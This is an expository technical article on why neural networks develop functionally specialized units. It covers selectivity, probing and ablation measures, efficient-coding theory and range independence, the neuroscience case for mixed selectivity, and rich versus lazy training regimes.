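# Task Structure and Resource Constraints as Causes of Functional Specialization in Neural Networks

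## What functional specialization is and how it is measured

A neural network is functionally specialized when different units do different jobs, so that removing some units harms one job and largely spares the others. A network that learns both grammar and arithmetic might use separate units for each, or it might use nearly all of its units for both. Trained networks show specialization, sharing and many mixtures of the two, although they are nearly all trained the same way, by gradient descent, which changes the connection weights a little at a time in the direction that lowers the error. Researchers have therefore looked for the cause in the tasks, which can be more or less separable, and in the network, which can have more or less spare capacity.

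An ability is easier to inspect or remove when it sits in units that do little else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes locating an ability as a standard first step in editing what a model knows, but adds that a correct location does not guarantee control.

### Units and what they respond to

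A unit, or neuron, is one element of a network's hidden layer, the layer between input and output. It adds up the values it receives, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activity, a single number for each input to the network. A common nonlinear function, the rectifier or ReLU, turns every negative sum into zero, so a unit can have zero activity on some inputs.

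A unit with pure selectivity responds to a single task variable, such as the colour of an object, while a unit with mixed selectivity responds to several. Both terms come from neuroscience. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) described single neurons in the prefrontal cortex that respond to mixtures of task variables. In *Mixed selectivity*, Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) require that the variables be statistically independent, and they distinguish linear mixing, in which the activity is a weighted sum of the responses to each variable, from nonlinear mixing, in which it isn't. They consider pure selectivity the exception in most of the cortex. They call mixing "almost unavoidable" in artificial networks, because a unit that sums inputs carrying different signals will respond to all of them unless training drives the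 unwanted weights to zero.

Mixing is also useful, because some tasks can't be solved by applying a threshold to a weighted sum of pure units. Suppose a stimulus $S$ and a context $C$ each take the value 0 or 1, and the network must respond when they are equal. An output that responds when $w_1S + w_2C > \theta$ can't do this. The two equal cases require $0 > \theta$ and $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. The two unequal cases require $w_1 < \theta$ and $w_2 < \theta$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 < 2\theta$, a contradiction. Adding one nonlinear mixed unit with activity $SC$ makes the task solvable, since $2SC - S - C$ equals 0 in the equal cases and $-1$ in the unequal ones. Tye and colleagues describe this geometrically. With pure units, the four combinations of stimulus and context are the corners of a flat rectangle. A nonlinear mixed unit turns the rectangle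 into a tetrahedron, where a plane can separate any group of corners from the rest.

*Evaluating theories of neural information integration during visual search* treats mixed selectivity and functional specialization as complementary, because neurons in a specialized circuit may encode several variables, but only those relevant to that circuit's computation. A unit that mixes stimulus and context can therefore still be specialized if both variables serve the same computation. Mixing counts against specialization when the variables belong to different computations.

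### Wiring and function

"Module" is an ambiguous word, because a group of units can stand out by its wiring or by what it does. Structural modularity is the degree to which connections cluster inside groups. The usual measure is the $Q$ metric, the share of connections that fall inside groups minus the share that would fall there if one rewired the network at random while keeping each unit's number of connections. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, work it out for two equal groups with every possible connection inside each group and a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between them. A share $1/(1+p)$ of all connections then lies inside the groups, against one half by chance, so

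$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}.$$

$Q$ is 0 when the two groups are fully connected to each other and $1/2$ when nothing connects them. It is about 0.41 when one tenth of the possible connections between them are present.

Functional modularity describes how the parts of a network divide its work, and it has no universally accepted measure. Béna and Goodman start from properties that the philosopher Jerry Fodor and later writers attributed to modules of the mind. A module carries out a sub-function of some larger function; it responds only to certain kinds of input; damage to it leaves the other modules working; and it has limited access to information outside itself. Modular wiring does not guarantee any of these properties. In Béna and Goodman's experiments on small two-module networks that read pairs of digits, even networks whose wiring had a $Q$ above 0.4 showed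 only weak specialization.

Some researchers apply $Q$ to activity instead of weights. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) computes a structural $Q$ from the connection weights of a recurrent network and a functional $Q$ from the correlations between its neurons' activities. The functional $Q$ finds groups of neurons that are active together, but a group could have a high score without being necessary for anything. The functional $Q$ also doesn't identify what a group does, because that requires a measurement that refers to the task.

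### Selectivity, probing and ablation

Selectivity is a matter of which inputs drive a unit. One records the unit's activity on inputs from each task or domain and compares. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, use a simple share: if $M_{d,n}$ is the average size of neuron $n$'s activity on domain $d$, its share for that domain is

$$\sigma_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'} M_{d',n}}.$$

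With four domains, a neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 for each, and a neuron active for only one domain has a share of 1 for that domain. Armstrong and colleagues count a neuron as strongly selective if its share for any domain is above 0.60.

The number of units counted as mixed depends on the definition of mixed selectivity. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* counts a unit as selective to a variable if it responds differently to the variable's values, and sorts the mixed units of a trained recurrent network into four kinds. One kind, about 21.6 per cent of units, responds to both the task rule and the stimulus. The other three respond to both rules, to both colours or to both directions of motion. Each of these pairs is arguably two values of one variable, so responding to both would not by itself make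 a unit mixed under the definition of Tye and colleagues.

Selectivity is easy to measure, but it is only a correlation. Béna and Goodman repeat a comparison by Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson, in which imaging a car's speedometer reveals the car's speed but very little about the mechanism that moves it.

Probing tests what information an outside observer could read from the activity of a unit or group of units. The experimenter freezes the trained network, records the group's activity on many inputs, and trains a separate small classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the input from that activity alone. If the probe does well on new inputs, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Researchers have warned of this for years. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence representations can encode linguistic properties incidentally, when the main task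 doesn't require them. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the difference between available and causally used information well established. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them.

The usual intervention is ablation. The experimenter switches off a group of units, or replaces their activity, and measures which abilities suffer. Setting activity to zero is simplest, but zero may be a value that the unit rarely takes, and part of the damage may then come from the strangeness of the input to later layers. Alternatives are the unit's average activity or its activity on a different version of the same problem. A control is also necessary, since removing enough units of any kind will hurt. Armstrong and colleagues subtract the damage from switching off equally many units chosen at random:

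$$\Delta_{d' \to d} = \text{loss}_d(\text{units for } d' \text{ off}) - \text{loss}_d(\text{random units off}).$$

The values of $\Delta$ for every pair of domains form a damage matrix. In a specialized network the large entries lie on the diagonal, where the units removed and the ability tested belong to the same domain.

### Double dissociation

The smallest damage matrix with this pattern has two tasks and two groups of units. Removing group A harms the first task and spares the second, and removing group B does the reverse. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. As an example, two invented networks each name the colour and the shape of an object. There are five colours and five shapes, so guessing is right 20 per cent of the time. The table lists the networks' accuracies in per cent.

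| | Specialized network: colour | Specialized network: shape | Shared network: colour | Shared network: shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Group A off | 34 | 83 | 58 | 55 |
| Group B off | 83 | 27 | 56 | 59 |
| Probe on group A alone | 92 | 84 | 90 | 88 |
| Probe on group B alone | 76 | 92 | 89 | 90 |

If we knew only that removing group A ruins colour and spares shape, this would be weak evidence of specialization, because colour might just be the task that fails first under any damage. The result for group B rules this out, since removing that group ruins shape and spares colour. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case, in which removing neurons for language caused grammatical errors but largely preserved reasoning, and removing neurons for physical reasoning did the reverse.

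The probe rows are much less informative, because the specialized and shared networks have rather similar probe results even though they differ sharply under ablation. In the specialized network, a probe reads shape from group A with 84 per cent accuracy, yet the network loses only 7 points on shape when group A is removed. So group A holds shape information that the network hardly depends on.

Béna and Goodman define a score that measures the gap. $F^A$ and $F^B$ are the strength of each group's link to the first task minus the strength of its link to the second, with both strengths rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1. The specialization of the network is $|F^A - F^B|/2$. With the probe accuracies of the specialized network, $F^A = 0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$ and $F^B = 0.7 - 0.9 = -0.2$, which gives 0.15. If the link is instead the fraction of above-chance accuracy that ablation removes,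 $F^A = 0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$ and $F^B = 0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$, which gives 0.75. In Béna and Goodman's own networks, the probing, ablation and correlation scores followed similar trends, so the measures can agree, but they don't have to.

Information can end up in units where no task requires it, because any unit that receives a trace of a variable passes some of it on. As Tye and colleagues recount, Frank Rosenblatt's original perceptron had a middle layer with random connections to the input. Training had given the units in that layer no function, but a simple readout could still classify inputs from their activity. Similarly, Armstrong and colleagues could identify the academic subject of a question from activity in trained language models with over 85 per cent accuracy, but found no neurons dedicated to any subject.

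Ablation can also miss a group's function when another group duplicates it. If groups A and B can each do the colour task alone, removing either leaves performance unchanged, and an experimenter who removes one group at a time will conclude that neither is involved in the task. Barez and colleagues note that transformers often represent the same information in many components. Béna and Goodman cite work showing that even double dissociations can mislead when they rest on single lesions. A clean double dissociation is still the best evidence of the basic kinds described here, and it is stronger if it holds across several ablation methods and group sizes.

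### Interference and the two proposed causes

Jobs that share units can get in each other's way. Interference is the harm that learning or doing one task causes to another through the units they share. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the errors on two tasks and $g_1$ and $g_2$ their gradients with respect to the weights. A small learning step for the first task, of size $\eta$ along $-g_1$, changes the error on the second by approximately

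$$\Delta L_2 \approx -\eta \, g_1 \cdot g_2.$$

If the two tasks' gradients conflict, their dot product is negative and training on the first task makes the second worse. If they agree, training on one task helps the other, so sharing units is an advantage. If a rectifier unit outputs zero on every input of the second task, that task's gradient for the unit's weights is zero, and training on the first task can change those weights without harming the second. Dedicated units therefore protect against interference, but they also prevent training on one task from helping the other.

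Interference can also arise during use, when activity that carries one variable disturbs the readout of another. But according to *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, nonlinear mixed selectivity allows one population of neurons to carry several variables with minimal interference between their readouts.

The first proposed cause of specialization is separable tasks. A network can benefit from processing two variables separately when they vary independently and require different computations. There is little to divide when the variables nearly always change together, because a unit that tracks one already tracks the other. Béna and Goodman found specialization in their small networks only where the features of the environment were meaningfully separable.

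Scarce resources are the other proposed cause. A resource constraint limits or penalizes the number of units, the number of connections or the amount of activity. Béna and Goodman found specialization mainly under strong constraints. For networks in which both modules receive the whole input, they suggest that a module too small to do both tasks has to leave one to the other module. A related argument about brains concerns energy. Han and colleagues note that neural activity uses roughly 20 per cent of the human body's energy, and having a separate set of neurons for each kind of task is one way to keep most neurons inactive at any moment. This argument is weakened by the fact that scarcity can also favour sharing, since one unit that serves two tasks uses fewer resources than two units that serve one each. Which effect is stronger probably depends on which resource is scarce and whether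 the tasks have any computation in common.

### Pretraining and the neurons of a transformer

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model. The model receives a very large, mixed collection of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and learns at each position to predict the next token; the error is low when it gave the actual next token a high probability. Nobody labels the passages by task, so grammar, arithmetic and knowledge of people all enter through the same error signal. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers, the residual stream, for each token position and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both add their results to the stream. In the standard form that Barez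 and colleagues give, the feed-forward block adds

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $h$ is the stream at that position and $\sigma$ the nonlinear function. The feed-forward neurons are the entries of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$. A neuron's row of $W_1$ fixes what it responds to, and its column of $W_2$ fixes what it writes back when it is active. Many recent models use a variant in which a second set of weights gates each neuron, but the neurons sit in the same place, just before the final matrix. There are a great many of them: Armstrong and colleagues count 229,376 in Llama-3.2-3B and 458,752 in Mistral-7B, both small models by current standards.

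## Theory: which task variables get separate units

A theory of efficient coding combines the two proposed causes of specialization, separable tasks and scarce resources. Efficient coding is the old idea in neuroscience that a brain represents what it needs with as little activity as it can. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) used this idea to explain why some neurons respond to a single variable, and proved that the most efficient linear code separates variables that are statistically independent. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more precise condition for separation. In this theory, separation depends heavily on whether certain extreme combinations of the variables' values ever occur in the data, and much less on how often they occur.

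### The optimization problem

Each training example $i$ gives values to $d$ task variables, $s^{[i]} = (s_1^{[i]}, \dots, s_d^{[i]})$. The network turns these values into the activities $z$ of a layer of units, and a readout has to recover every variable exactly from those activities:

$$z = W_{\text{in}}s + b_{\text{in}}, \qquad s = W_{\text{out}}z + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad z \ge 0.$$

The last condition is non-negativity. A biological neuron can't fire at a negative rate, and a rectifier unit can't have negative activity. Many networks meet all three conditions, and the theory concerns the cheapest of them:

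$$\min \; \langle \lVert z \rVert^2 \rangle + \lambda\left(\lVert W_{\text{in}} \rVert^2 + \lVert W_{\text{out}} \rVert^2\right).$$

The first term is the sum of the units' squared activities, averaged over the training examples. The second is the sum of the squared weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly weights are penalized relative to activity. Without the second term, a network could shrink its activity towards zero and compensate with very large readout weights.

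The scarce resource here is energy rather than units, since the theorem assumes more units than variables. The weight term corresponds to weight decay, which is standard in machine learning, but Whittington and colleagues note that researchers in that field penalize activity less often.

Dorrell and colleagues call a representation modular if each unit depends on at most one variable, so that each row of $W_{\text{in}}$ has at most one nonzero entry. This is pure selectivity, a stricter condition than functional specialization.

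### Why the lowest joint value is decisive

Consider one unit that mixes two variables, and a pair of units that carry the same two variables separately with the same weights:

$$z = w_1s_1 + w_2s_2 + b, \qquad z' = w_1s_1 + b', \qquad z'' = w_2s_2 + b''.$$

For simplicity, let both variables have an average of zero and no correlation. The constants $b$, $b'$ and $b''$ keep the activities from going negative. Because activity is costly, each constant should be as small as possible, so

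$$b = -\min(w_1s_1 + w_2s_2), \qquad b' = -\min(w_1s_1), \qquad b'' = -\min(w_2s_2).$$

A unit's average squared activity equals its variance plus the square of its average, and the average is simply the constant. The variance of the mixed unit equals the sum of the variances of the separate units, because the variables are uncorrelated. The variances therefore cancel in the comparison, and the mixed unit is cheaper only if

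$$b^2 < b'^2 + b''^2.$$

If $w_1s_1$ and $w_2s_2$ reach their lowest values in the same training example, then $b = b' + b''$, and the mixed unit's cost is $2b'b''$ higher than the pair's. If the two lowest values never coincide, $b$ can be smaller, perhaps small enough to give the mixed unit the lower cost. Without non-negativity, all three constants would be zero and the costs would be equal, so there would be no reason to separate the variables.

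Whittington and colleagues worked out the case of independent variables. If each variable ranges from $-a$ to $a$, the lowest value of $0.8s_1 - 0.6s_2$ is $-1.4a$, so the mixed unit pays $1.96a^2$ for its constant. Separate units pay $0.64a^2 + 0.36a^2 = a^2$. For any number of units whose variances add up to a fixed total $C$, and variables with variance $\sigma^2$, the smallest activity cost for given weights is

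$$\langle \lVert z \rVert^2 \rangle = \left(1 + \frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\right)C + a^2 \sum_j \sum_{k \ne l} |M_{jk}||M_{jl}|,$$

where $M_{jk}$ is the weight from variable $k$ to unit $j$. The double sum is zero only if no unit has two nonzero weights, so every cheapest code is modular.

### The theorem and range independence

Dorrell and colleagues dropped the assumption of independence. Let $\bar s_j$ be variable $j$ minus its average, with its sign chosen so that its lowest value is no farther from zero than its highest. The cheapest representation is modular if and only if every weight vector $w$ that mixes two or more variables satisfies

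$$\left(\min_i w \cdot \bar s^{[i]}\right)^2 + \sum_{j \ne k} w_jw_k\langle \bar s_j \bar s_k\rangle \; > \; \sum_j \left(w_j \min_i \bar s_j^{[i]}\right)^2.$$

The left side is the energy a mixed unit uses for its constant, plus a correction for correlations between the variables. The right side is the energy separate units use for their constants. If any $w$ violates the inequality, the corresponding mixed unit would save energy, and the best code contains some mixing.

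The coefficient $\lambda$ doesn't appear in the inequality. For given encoding strengths, a modular code already minimizes the weight penalty, so a small amount of mixing changes that penalty only at second order. The activity penalty changes at first order, so it determines whether a small amount of mixing lowers the total penalty.

The theorem has a simple corollary. Suppose that for every choice of extremes $e_j \in \{\min_i s_j^{[i]}, \max_i s_j^{[i]}\}$, one for each variable, there is a training example $i$ with

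$$s_j^{[i]} = e_j \quad \text{for all } j.$$

Two variables are range independent if the extreme values of one can occur together with the extreme values of the other, however rare these combinations are. On a plot of the two variables, the data reach all four corners of the rectangle that encloses them. When variables are range independent, the representation that uses the fewest resources is modular, with separate units for each variable.

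Statistical independence guarantees range independence, because the probability of a corner is then a product of probabilities that are all above zero. The reverse doesn't hold. For example, two binary variables that each equal 1 half the time and agree in 98 per cent of examples are strongly correlated, but they are range independent because all four combinations occur. Two separate units for these variables have a total average squared activity of 1, compared with 1.02 for a unit that codes the difference, $s_1 - s_2 + 1$, and 1.98 for a unit that codes the sum. Separate units therefore still have the lowest activity, but their advantage over the difference unit is only 0.02, which equals the share of examples in which the variables disagree.

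Modularity does not require full range independence. Dorrell and colleagues showed that their inequalities are equivalent to a geometric test, in which the region spanned by the data must enclose an ellipse computed from the variables' lowest values and correlations. For two variables spread evenly over a square, the ellipse is the circle that just fits inside. Separate units therefore remain better than mixed ones as all four corners are cut off, until the square is almost a regular octagon.

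### A worked example

Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ each be 0 or 1. The table lists squared activities, summed over both units for codes that have two. For the first two codes, all four combinations of $s_1$ and $s_2$ are equally likely. For the other three codes, (0,0) never occurs and the remaining combinations are equally likely.

| Combination | $s_1+s_2$ | $s_1$ and $s_2$ | $s_1+s_2-1$ | $s_1$ and $s_2$ | $1-s_1$ and $1-s_2$ |
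|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | absent | absent | absent |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |

With all four combinations, the separate units use less energy than the sum unit, 1 against 1.5. Without (0,0), the sum is always at least 1, so we can subtract 1 from the sum unit's activity, which lowers its energy to 1/3. The same separate units now use 4/3. If they code $1 - s_1$ and $1 - s_2$ instead, each unit is inactive when its variable is 1, which is now the more common value. This lowers their energy to 2/3, which is still more than the sum unit uses.

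It is not a full code, however, because it has the same activity for (0,1) and (1,0), and the readout has to tell these apart. A fair comparison keeps the separate units and moves part of their job to the sum unit. Let the three units be $a(1-s_1)$, $a(1-s_2)$ and $b(s_1+s_2-1)$, with $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, so that the squared input weights of each variable always add up to 1. The activity cost is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}a^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}b^2 = \tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}b^2,$$

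and the smallest readout weights that recover both variables have a squared sum of $2/(1-b^4)$. For small $b$, the saving in activity grows with $b^2$ and the extra weight cost only with $b^4$. Some mixing therefore pays at any price $\lambda$. Complete mixing never does, because the readout weights become infinite as $b$ approaches 1. If all four combinations occur, adding a little of the sum unit to the separate units raises the activity cost from 1 to $1 + b^2/2$, and no mixing of this kind pays.

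### Tests in trained networks

Whittington and colleagues trained linear networks with one hidden layer on scrambled mixtures of six independent variables. With non-negativity, an activity penalty and a weight penalty, each variable got its own units. When any one of these constraints was missing, the networks mixed the variables. This supports the view that separable variables get separate units only if the network is also under pressure to keep activity and weights small. In deep rectifier networks given nonlinearly distorted inputs, units mixed the variables in the early layers but separated them in the later layers. The theory applies best to these later layers, where activity is close to a linear function of the variables.

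Dorrell and colleagues separated the effects of range independence and statistical independence by changing the training data in several ways that made the variables equally dependent. One network received an image of 81 pixels, one of them lit, and was trained to output two numbers from 1 to 9: the region of the image that contained the lit pixel, and the pixel's position within that region. It had 25 rectifier units and penalties on weights and activity. When the training data included every combination of the two numbers, the units divided into one group for each number. Removing a single example from a corner of the range didn't undo this separation, but removing more of the corner produced mixed units. Removing examples along the diagonal disrupted the separation much less, as did repeating some examples to create a correlation. The same pattern appeared in a nonlinear network that reproduced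 three variables and in a network that compressed images of three-dimensional scenes.

Recurrent networks, whose units feed back into themselves over time, can be trained to produce two cosine waves whose frequencies determine which corners are missing. For example, $\cos t$ and $\cos 2t$ never reach their lowest value, $-1$, together, because $\cos 2t$ is at its highest whenever $\cos t$ is at its lowest. Dorrell and colleagues proved that the best linear recurrent network mixes two waves in the same units if one frequency is a whole multiple of the other. If the ratio is irrational, the waves come arbitrarily close to every pair of values, and the best network gives them separate units. For ratios such as 3 to 2, the proof is incomplete, but simulations also gave separate units. Rectifier networks with 16 units followed the same rule on a harder task that required multiplying signals.

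In another experiment, a recurrent network of 64 units learned to imitate a teacher network with two. The larger network still coded the two teacher units separately when their activities were correlated, as long as extreme combinations of the two occurred. Separate coding broke down when the researchers removed those combinations, and broke down more slowly when they only made them rarer. The frequency of extreme combinations therefore seems to matter in practice, which the exact theorem does not predict.

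All these networks were trained with explicit penalties, so the experiments are good evidence about which data produce separate units when a network is under pressure to economize. They don't show that ordinary training creates this pressure.

### Grid cells and rewards

The theory has been applied to the brain's grid cells, neurons in the rodent entorhinal cortex that fire at positions forming a hexagonal lattice. Two earlier experiments on these cells gave conflicting results. Charlotte Boccara's group found that the lattice warped towards places where the animals received rewards, so the cells encoded both position and reward. William Butler's group found that rewards rotated the lattice but the cells still encoded only position.

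Whittington and colleagues attribute the difference to space and reward being independent in the second experiment but not in the first. Dorrell and colleagues object that they weren't independent in either, since Butler's animals also found rewards in some places far more often than in others. But Butler's experiment included periods of foraging for randomly placed rewards, which made every combination of position and reward possible. In Boccara's experiment, the possible reward sites stayed fixed for the day, which ruled out many combinations.

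To check this explanation, Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to track both their own position and their displacement from a reward. The reward was at a random place in some rooms and at one of two fixed places in the others. The units for position and reward stayed separate as the share of rooms with fixed reward places rose, and mixed only when every room was of that kind. The result fits both experiments, but the explanation was proposed after them and tested in simulation, and Dorrell and colleagues call for experimental validation.

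Some of the mixed selectivity reported in brains or artificial networks may be pure selectivity for a variable that nobody measured. In the same work, Dorrell and colleagues trained networks to track three objects whose positions were correlated but range independent, and each unit coded one object. An experimenter who knew of only two objects would have classified the units for the third as mixed, because the third object's position correlated with those of the other two.

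### Limits of the theory

The theorem assumes perfect reconstruction, so even the rarest example can affect whether variables separate. Real networks tolerate some error. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network on the four corners of a square, one of which had a probability of 0.01. With a heavy penalty on errors, the network reproduced all four points and kept the variables separate. With a lower penalty, it failed to reproduce the rare point accurately and mixed the variables. The same could happen with any data in which many combinations of variables are rare, as they may well be in web text.

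A second limit is that the units have to be linear functions of the variables. Whittington and colleagues had proved a further theorem about networks that receive only mixtures of the variables, but Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in it, and the corrected paper includes a counterexample. In the counterexample, four rectifier units form two opposed pairs. One pair carries the positive and negative parts of $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt 2$, and the other carries those of $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt 2$. No unit needs a constant, because one member of each pair is silent while the other is active. For independent variables spread evenly from $-1$ to $1$, the penalty on this code is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with equally large readout weights. The penalty would also be 2/3 if one opposed pair carried $s_1$ and the other carried $s_2$, so the nonlinear code removes the extra penalty on mixing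 but doesn't make mixing better than separation. Whittington and colleagues therefore restricted the theorem to linear codes, an assumption that Dorrell and colleagues make from the start. Penalized rectifier networks often end up with separate units, but the evidence for that is experimental.

Dorrell and colleagues extended the corollary to penalties that raise activity to any power above 1. If the penalty is proportional to activity itself, mixed and separate codes can tie even when every corner is present. In the worked example, the sum unit's average activity is 1, and the separate pair's averages also total 1. The theorem classifies codes only as mixed or separate, whereas trained networks mix variables to varying degrees. For variables with several dimensions, such as an angle on a circle, range independence guarantees separation, but the exact boundary between separation and mixing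 is unknown.

### The case for mixing

A rival theory is based on what a code allows the next layer to do. In *Why neurons mix*, Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that highly specialized neurons would limit a brain to a few simple tasks. Their argument is about dimensionality, the fewest coordinate axes needed to locate all of a population's response patterns.

Suppose two variables have $k$ values each, which gives $k^2$ combinations. Neurons selective for only one variable span at most $k-1$ dimensions for each variable, plus one for the offset from zero, for a total of at most $2k-1$. Neurons that mix the variables nonlinearly, each in a different way, can span all $k^2$ dimensions. For $k = 10$, the maximum is 19 dimensions without mixing and 100 with it. The number of ways a linear readout can sort the combinations into two classes grows exponentially with the dimensionality. With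 two binary variables, a linear readout of neurons selective for only one variable can produce 14 of the 16 possible sortings. The other two separate the combinations in which the variables are equal from those in which they differ.

Rigotti and colleagues looked for this advantage in recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons from monkeys that had to remember two objects for one of two tasks. The estimated dimensionality reached its maximum of 24, the number of combinations of objects and task, once the researchers enlarged the population with artificial neurons resampled from the recorded ones. A simulated population of pure neurons stayed below 8. The dimensionality fell when the monkeys made errors on the recall task, so the high-dimensional code may well have contributed to performance, although this correlation can't prove it.

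Fusi and colleagues also argue that neurons are too scarce to serve only one task each. Training a monkey on a demanding task engages about 40 per cent of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons, so with a separate set of neurons for each task, the prefrontal cortex would run out after two or three tasks. This shortage favours sharing neurons across tasks, whereas in the efficient-coding theory neurons are plentiful and energy is scarce, which favours separate units when the variables are range independent.

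Fusi and colleagues acknowledge that high dimensionality has drawbacks. A readout trained on a few noisy examples may fit the noise, and it would do better with a code that keeps only the relevant dimension. Later recordings are also less uniform than the theory might suggest. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* found only limited nonlinear mixing in both areas. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* found distinct categories of neurons in only a few regions, all primary sensory areas, but the capacity for linear separation was near its maximum in every region.

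### Which assumptions decide

The two theories differ most in what they require of the readout. Dorrell and colleagues require it to recover each variable, so separate units are enough. Fusi and colleagues require it to produce arbitrary responses to combinations of variables, which a linear readout cannot do from separate units.

The efficient-coding theorem itself predicts mixing if the network must also represent a combination of the variables. Let $m$ be 1 when $s_1$ and $s_2$ are equal and 0 otherwise, and let the network represent all three. If the four combinations of $s_1$ and $s_2$ are equally likely, separate units for $s_1$, $s_2$ and $m$ have a total mean squared activity of 1.5. The mixed unit $s_1 + s_2 + m - 1$ has activity 2 when both $s_1$ and $s_2$ are 1, and is silent otherwise. Its mean squared activity is 1, so by the same reasoning as in the worked example, the best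 code includes some mixing. The mixed unit's response to a conjunction is the kind of nonlinear selectivity for $s_1$ and $s_2$ that Fusi and colleagues describe.

Every pair of these three variables is statistically independent, but the joint corner (0,0,0) never occurs. Dorrell and colleagues stated their corollary for pairs, and this example shows that checking pairs isn't enough when there are three or more variables.

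The theories also differ in whether they assume the readouts are known in advance. The efficient-coding theory fixes them beforehand, while a high-dimensional code is useful to a brain that doesn't yet know which combinations of variables will matter. Whittington and colleagues suggest that mixing is common in animals overtrained on a few trial types, since an animal can then treat each type as its own category, and that separation is better when the animal must handle new combinations of familiar variables. Network depth may partly reconcile the two theories, since the early layers of Whittington and colleagues' deep networks mixed variables to carry out nonlinear computations and the later layers separated them.

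Both theories describe which code would be best for a given purpose, but a network trained by gradient descent may learn a different one, depending on the size of its initial weights and how much its hidden units change during training.

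## Rich and lazy learning: when training builds separate units for each task

A network starts training with random weights, and their size strongly affects how its hidden units develop. If the initial weights are small, the hidden units change substantially and come to reflect the structure of the tasks. This is called the rich regime. Large initial weights lead to the lazy regime, where the hidden units stay close to their random start and most of the learning happens in the output weights. Separate units for each task develop mainly in the rich regime, but rich learning can also produce units that serve every task.

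### How the initial weights set the regime

A network with one hidden layer of rectifier units computes

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j\,[w_j \cdot x]_+,$$

where $w_j$ holds the incoming weights of unit $j$, $a_j$ is its outgoing weight, and $[\cdot]_+$ is the rectifier. Let $e = y - f(x)$ be the error on an example with target $y$. Gradient descent on half the average squared error, in very small steps, changes the weights at the rates

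$$\frac{da_j}{dt} = \langle e\,[w_j \cdot x]_+ \rangle, \qquad \frac{dw_j}{dt} = a_j \langle e\,x\,\mathbb{1}[w_j \cdot x > 0] \rangle.$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over the training examples, and the last factor is 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise. Each layer's weights change at a rate proportional to the other layer's weights. Suppose we multiply all the initial weights by a large number $\lambda$ but keep the initial output near zero. For the same error, each weight then changes $\lambda$ times as fast. The output depends on products of two weights, so it changes $\lambda^2$ times as fast. The network therefore fits the data in about $1/\lambda^2$ of the time, so each weight moves only $1/\lambda$ as far. Relative to its initial size, each weight changes only $1/\lambda^2$ as much.

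Two units are enough to see the difference. Let the only input be 1 and the target be 1. Both units have incoming weight $\lambda$, and their outgoing weights are $\lambda$ and $-\lambda$, so their contributions cancel at the start. Solving the equations shows that training multiplies both weights of the first unit by some factor $r$ and divides both weights of the second by $r$, until

$$\lambda^2\left(r^2 - \frac{1}{r^2}\right) = 1.$$

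For $\lambda = 10$, $r$ is 1.0025, so every weight changes by only 0.25%, and the units contribute 100.5 and $-99.5$ after training. For $\lambda = 0.1$, $r$ is about 10, so the first unit's weights grow from 0.1 to 1 while the second's shrink to 0.01, and the first unit produces almost all of the output.

When only the incoming weights start large, the outgoing weights change quickly during training and the incoming ones change slowly. The hidden layer then stays close to a fixed random transformation of the input, so most of its units have mixed selectivity.

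Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the lazy regime its name. Earlier work had shown that very wide networks can reach zero training error while their weights hardly move. Chizat and colleagues traced this to a choice of scale, often an implicit one, rather than to width itself. Let $h(w)$ be the network's outputs on the data, $w_0$ its initial weights and $y^*$ the targets. Training with squared error is lazy if

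$$\lVert h(w_0) - y^* \rVert \, \frac{\lVert D^2h(w_0) \rVert}{\lVert Dh(w_0) \rVert^2} \ll 1,$$

where $Dh$ is the rate at which the outputs change with the weights and $D^2h$ is the rate at which $Dh$ itself changes. The network then behaves throughout training as if its outputs were a linear function of its weights. Multiplying the outputs by a constant $\alpha$ divides the left side by $\alpha$, as long as the initial error doesn't grow. Width matters only through the way the network scales its output. A sum over $m$ units multiplied by $1/\sqrt m$ becomes lazy as $m$ grows, but a sum multiplied by $1/m$ does not.

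In one experiment, Chizat and colleagues trained networks on data generated by a three-unit network. When the initial weights were small, the trained units aligned with those three. Networks with large initial weights fit the training data equally well, but their units did not align with the original three, and they did worse on new data. Standard convolutional networks for images also lost accuracy as their training became lazier, so lazy training is unlikely to explain their success. These results don't establish which regime large language models train in.

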